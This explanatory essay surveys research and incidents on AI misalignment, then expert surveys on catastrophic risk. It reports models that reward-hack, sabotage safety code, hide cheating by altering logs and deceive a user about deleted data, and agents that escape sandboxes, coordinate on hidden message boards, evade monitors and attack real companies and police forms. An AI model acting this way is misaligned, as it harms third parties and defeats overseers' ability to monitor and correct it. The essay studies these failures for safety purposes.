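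*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the resulting model can still refuse openly harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse, which also distinguishes it from a model whose safety training has worn off. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the misalignment appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger would have missed it.

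Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. A very small change to the network can cause it. One explanation is that training can more easily make a model careless or malicious in general than make it give bad advice on one subject and good advice on all others.

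In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this explanation. They compared the network's internal activity before and after the narrow training, and the changes on the training prompts overlapped considerably with the changes on unrelated questions. They also tried different training schedules, hoping to get a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, but found no good example. However, the misalignment varied from question to question. The model's activity before the narrow training partly predicted which answers would go wrong, which suggests that the training builds on tendencies the model already had.

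Developers would not normally train a model on thousands of examples of sabotaged code, so it was unclear whether ordinary training could have the same effect. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first taught a pre-trained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on documents that described the cheats or by mentioning them in the prompt. One cheat ends a program early with a signal that means success, so its tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these cheats.

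The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. No task rewarded it for anything worse, but when it started cheating regularly, its scores also rose on every measure of misalignment in the study. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a harmless answer. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

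After standard safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned when it acted as an agent. Three other measures did work, including preventing the cheating itself and making the safety training more varied.

The third remedy, which Anthropic's researchers call *inoculation prompting*, was to add a line to the model's training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As in the control with the security class, the same act had much less effect on the model's general behaviour when it was permitted. But the remedy doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer would still need to prevent the model from faking its test results.

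This experiment is more realistic than Betley and colleagues' because the tasks and the training method came from a real company's work. But the researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable and supplied the model with ways to cheat. METR inferred that OpenAI's training had rewarded o3's shortcuts, which suggests that models sometimes find cheats unaided. It is less certain that the other unwanted behaviour would follow in a released model, because developers who notice the problem can apply the remedies.

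### Consistent errors and random ones

The models in these experiments misbehaved only some of the time. An agent that usually works well but occasionally does something destructive poses a different danger from one that consistently pursues a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more typical. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into *bias*, which stays the same from run to run, and *variance*, which changes at random.

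Suppose a controller should set a valve to 50. If it always chooses 60, its mean squared error is 10² = 100, and all of that is bias. If it chooses 40 half the time and 60 half the time, the mean squared error is again 100, but the average setting is correct, so all of it is variance. In general,

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0% for the first controller and 100% for the second. A controller that chose 50 half the time and 64 the other half would have a squared bias of 49 and a variance of 49, so its errors would be 50% incoherent.

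Hägele and colleagues found that, on every task and with every leading model they measured, failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size was less clear and varied between experiments. The researchers concluded that making models larger will probably not remove incoherent failures, and suggested that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

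The comparison makes sense because random errors do not push towards any particular outcome. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each moving some quantity up or down by one unit. If a wrong goal makes every step go in the same direction, the quantity ends up 100 units from where it began, but if the steps are random, it typically ends up about 10 units away. A controller that randomly opens the wrong valve might blow up a chemical plant, but it would not work to stop the repair crew, as an agent with a wrong goal might.

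Random errors are in some respects easier to guard against than bias. Averaging the answers from ten independent runs cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Random errors are also less likely than a bias to affect every user of a shared model at once. These advantages help little when a single action does irreversible damage. Industrial accidents can be very serious, as Bhopal was, and Perrow's theory concerns systems in which small, unrelated failures combine. The results therefore make the argument from power-seeking somewhat less persuasive but do little to weaken the argument from interacting systems.

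The measure counts any rare failure as mostly incoherent, even if each attempt is skilful and well directed. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total is *p*, so the incoherent share, which is the variance divided by the total, is 1 − *p*. By this calculation, a model that sabotages its work in 12% of runs makes errors that are 88% incoherent. Variance between runs shows that a failure is hard to predict, but the actions within a single run could still consistently serve one goal. If a system were capable enough, one such run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

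The incoherent share also doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. A model could become more reliable while a growing share of its remaining errors was random. This would be an improvement overall, though people might find those errors harder to anticipate.

### Models that suspect a test

An experiment is a good guide to a model's behaviour only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Unlike the agent in CoinRun, the leading models of 2026 often detect that they are in an experiment, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

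Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions. Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use but has stricter safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic compared Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox without authorisation in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The rate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 3.3%.

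The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and may then act as it would have anyway. But a rate this high leaves very few cases without the suspicion to compare against. In a test with 1,000 runs, the model would raise the possibility in 960 and not in the other 40. If it misbehaved 3% of the time, those 40 runs would contain about one instance on average, which is too few to show whether suspicion makes a difference.

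Anthropic has looked for test awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading this activity looks for signs of awareness, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As the post points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse.

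Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they also disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be true. The rate of unauthorised action fell thirteenfold, which would be surprising if training had achieved nothing, since Mythos 5 already showed considerable test awareness and still misbehaved often. But the data do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

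A model that suspects a test may behave worse as well as better, because it may take more liberties if it thinks that nothing around it is real. The measured rate of misbehaviour can therefore be higher or lower than the true rate. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

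A model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to detect such thoughts, and it is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives the details. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present.

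UK AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. UK AISI measured what a model could do on request with its safeguards switched off, whereas Anthropic measured how often a model overstepped without being asked, so these results are compatible with the low rate of unauthorised action that Anthropic found.

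Together, the results suggest that the newest models are less inclined to overstep in tests but more able to do so unnoticed. The tests are still worth using. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasoned that the situation was simulated, because its reasons may be poor and it may reach the same conclusion about a real situation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the suspicion might be causing it.

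## Real incidents in 2025 and 2026

Real incidents avoid part of the problem with tests, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model suspected it was in an experiment. Between July 2025 and October 2026, AI agents deleted a company's data, broke into other companies' computers and sent the police an invented tip, though nobody had asked them to. Most of these cases began as tests that reached the outside world, so they are better evidence of what models do with some safeguards removed than of how models behave in everyday use.

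### A deleted database

A well-known case from July 2025 happened in ordinary use. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent nevertheless emptied the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data and, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data from an earlier version.

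Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate the development database from the live one. The freeze had been only an instruction that nothing in the software enforced. Emptying the database did not help with the task, so this failure looks more like the unpredictable errors that Hägele and colleagues measured than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

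### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving and submitting a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet. It left out safeguards that it applies to its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

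The agents got out of their sandboxes, reasoned that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents were also able to read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

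| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared storage service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the service as a message board, and sees agents on the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
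| 7 to 8 July | Testing resumes, and the agents rebuild the message board and get back on the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it informs Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets.

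The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the storage service as a message board and as a route through the network. They decided they did not need to stop the test. When the service crashed a week later, OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and resumed testing within two days. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it in use in May.

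### Why the agents did it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The agents' message board provides evidence of their persistence. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may have no solution. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion.

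Much of the attack did not even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct flag, which they could work out from public code. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program had no such check, so the extra attacks did not improve the agents' scores.

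METR had inferred from o3's fake kernel in 2025 that similar tricks had earned reward in training. OpenAI had access to its own training records and found such rewards for the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set a particular time on a social media post. The website did not allow this, so the agent took control of the underlying computer and changed the time there.

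This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI thinks the rewards may have contributed to the attack. A trend in one training run is weaker evidence of the cause than a controlled experiment would be, but it is consistent with what MacDiarmid and colleagues found when they let a model learn to cheat.

Communication made the agents more capable and sometimes less careful. They divided the work, shared stolen credentials and continued from where others had stopped. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This is some of the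 best evidence for the argument from interacting systems, since the group did what some of its members might not have done alone.

The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating by erasing or altering their own outputs and logs. OpenAI found that these attempts targeted the automated scoring program, and saw little sign that the models tried to deceive human reviewers.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate 91-page analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alert of 27 June and the final days of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

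### Anthropic's tests and Meta's disclosure

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open.

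| Model | What it did | Damage | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software | 15 real systems installed it, and the model used one security company's credentials to get further into its systems | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
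| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Gained unauthorised access to that company's systems | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The two companies that Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's search had also missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these.

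In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence piece by piece, without the task's history, to other copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system.

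Anthropic therefore named two faults in the models themselves: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, or continuing with a task even when it might do harm. The company could not find a single cause in training. In the same experiments, Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points and it usually kept attacking, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

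In the same weeks, Meta disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, as Sabin notes. Three leading developers have reported such cases, so the cause is unlikely to be specific to one company's training or security.

### The false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different set of cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal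 and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

The most widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. On 18 July, its task was to visit randomly chosen web pages, make up something a person might do there, and do it. One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a tip form. The model filled in the form with a claim to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page gave no description of the killer.

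The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

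Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, which means working around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the evaded fees and browsing limits better than the tip, since nothing was blocking Haiku 4.5. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The tip is therefore a small real example of the argument from incomplete goals, because Anthropic's staff listed the harms they had thought of and the model did one that was not on the list.

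### Ordinary engineering failure?

Several outside experts criticised OpenAI for failing to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had cheated at its task rather than gone rogue. Woodward thought its ability to combine several flaws stood out, though its methods were not wholly new. He also thought it was probably slightly reckless to let the agent get so far. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security, called the testing normal but thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. Saxe also thought models had become powerful enough for such failures to do real damage, and expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. Stephen Casper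 of Harvard judged that the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored.

Facts that emerged later support this criticism. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake. OpenAI had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. When OpenAI later ran the monitor on the records, it found that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

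A faulty sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes this point in the same article. He accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

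Both explanations fit Wiener's argument, because better engineering can help people step in even when a system's purpose is still wrong. Engineers had likewise switched off a safeguard before the Uber crash.

### What incident databases can count

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that groups reports of harm from AI into numbered incidents. It is useful for establishing that a kind of failure has happened, finding the original reports and looking for patterns across companies. There were many disclosures within a few months, but counting them may not be a good way to measure the risk.

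Its totals are much harder to interpret, because what counts as one incident varies. One entry concerns chatbots that allegedly endorsed suicide in a single session, while another covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders and other harms. The database lists the attacks by Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor, whose entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the break-ins by Anthropic's models at all three companies. The number of reports attached to an incident also depends on how much attention it attracted.

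Incident databases include only incidents that someone has noticed and disclosed. The Opus 4.6 break-in went undetected for about seven months, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had published its own case. A rise in recorded incidents may therefore mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that companies are searching harder.

A catalogue of incidents also leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong, so a rate cannot be calculated from it. The closest available figure comes from tests by UK AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate for that test could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

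Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, which is very different from UK AISI's figure. UK AISI had switched on internet access for its test, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did. Neither figure can predict how often a model would cause harm when ordinary customers use it, since they rarely ask it to attack a computer.

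Some models take unauthorised or harmful actions much more often than others. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* reports that UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs with models from the two companies, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

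### From these incidents to a catastrophe

The incidents match several theoretical predictions. Agents gamed a test, as research on reward hacking would suggest, and gathered resources as a means to other ends, as instrumental convergence predicts. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to buy a number with payment credentials.

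These examples support a modest version of the argument about power. The agents took what they needed to finish a test, and Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI could still stop its agents. It began shutting down the test runs on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

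The harm was also limited, and the companies have largely repaired the faults they found. OpenAI's tests after the incident suggest that the instructions and software around its public products can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But agents that are used often enough could still carry out many attacks. If agents without these protections attacked in 20% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 2,000 attacks in a million runs.

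Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but that another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat this as true.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite these events to support their view that AI is a normal technology. Faults appeared while the stakes were fairly low, and companies responded with familiar engineering. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the weeks before it are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism. Staff saw the agents' message board in May and again in June, and had the power to stop the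 test, but let it continue because they did not understand what they were seeing.

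## Surveys that ask researchers how likely catastrophe is

Incident records cannot show how likely a global catastrophe is, so several groups have asked AI researchers for estimates. In the largest survey to ask about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the typical researcher put the chance at about 5%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first such surveys, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how this would turn out for humanity in the long run.

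| Group | Replies | Average chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 18% |
| People at two conferences on human-level AI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 8% |

The median reply to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave machines an even chance of reaching human-level intelligence between 2040 and 2050. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. But 42% of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on human-level AI, and their average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited authors. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which groups Müller and Bostrom invited.

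### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, instead invited every author it could reach who had published at leading AI conferences in the previous year to take its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whether or not they had shown an interest in AI risk. It has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", and the latest detailed results appear to be those of October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports them together with the 2022 results.

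| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the authors had published | Two conferences | Two conferences | Five conferences and a journal |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely good long-run outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
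| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

*High-level machine intelligence* here means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asked each respondent to estimate when it would arrive by giving three pairs of probabilities and years, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2047.

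That date moved by only one year in the six years before 2022, then by 13 years in little more than one. The 2023 survey followed an eventful year that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider pool of authors did not cause the change, since people from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Although researchers expected the technology sooner, the mean chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

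### What researchers answered about extinction

Nearly every respondent in 2023 answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. For the first, they had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, each person received one of three wordings at random. All three concerned the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but differed in the cause or the time limit.

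| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Of all respondents, 95% answered one of the three wordings, and 97% answered the question in the last row. The smaller numbers in the first three rows have led some readers to think, wrongly, that most respondents skipped the subject.

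For the first wording, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a few high answers pulled up the mean without affecting the median. Suppose seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is 113 divided by 7, or about 16%. If the last researcher answered 20% instead of 70%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would stay at 5%.

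Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can mislead. The median describes a typical researcher but hides how much researchers disagree. The mean reflects the strength of the minority's concern, but few researchers may hold a view close to it. The real answers were as spread out as those in the example. Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

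Many individual respondents also thought both very good and very bad outcomes were possible. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The respondents therefore can't be divided simply into people who expect disaster and people who rule it out.

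### How wording changes the answers

In 2022, the 149 people who answered a question about extinction from AI in general gave a median probability of 5%, while the 162 who answered a question about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median of 10%. These answers seem contradictory. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general.

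Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Grace (2022), who leads the survey, called the result odd and suggested that it might come from the difference between the two groups, since the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. If 51 out of 100 people answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but if two of the 51 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

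With about 150 people answering each question, chance could easily produce such a jump. The 2023 samples were several times larger and gave the same two medians, but the shares of people answering at least 10% were close, at 51% and 47%. That gap could still be chance, or it might be a real effect of wording, because naming a particular cause can make an outcome easier to imagine. Either way, the results are not good evidence that researchers consider loss of control twice as likely as extinction from AI in general.

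Wording had a much larger effect on dates. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, but the forecasts gave an even chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

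Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but the two sets of questions differed in several ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem more distant. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in their preprint that people may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

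The forecasts depended even on whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability. Those given a probability and asked for the year expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those given a year and asked for the probability expected it in 34. AI Impacts gives the two versions of the question equal weight, so the 2047 forecast falls between two quite different answers.

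The answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5% or 10% under all four wordings. But every wording asked for a percentage, so the format itself could still have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen examples of the odds of very unlikely events gave far lower estimates.

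AI researchers might be prone to the same effect. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 5% because these are the smallest numbers that come to mind, when 0.01% would be closer to what they believe. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have more quantitative training than the general public, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. The second point is some evidence against the effect, but people who already worry about a risk probably also spend more time thinking about it. Showing the examples to a random half of the researchers would test for the effect directly.

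### Who replies and who does not

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which is common for a survey of that size. University College London's larger survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate, and one analysis found an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A typical response rate can still produce a biased sample if worried researchers are more willing to reply.

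In 2023, 58% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but researchers with that view may have been more likely to reply than the rest. If they were 1.4 times as likely, they would make up just under half of everyone AI Impacts contacted, and the true median would be below 5%. If they were three times as likely, they would still make up nearly a third. They would have to be about 12 times as likely for their true share to be as low as a tenth. A modest bias could therefore lower the median, but only an extreme one would mean that few researchers see a substantial risk.

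AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid participants, typically $50, to give people without strong opinions a reason to reply. About 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

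Some groups replied less often than others. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they gave higher estimates of extinction, so their lower response rate would have made the results look too optimistic. AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might account for about 10% of refusals, but the organisers think that figure is probably too high.

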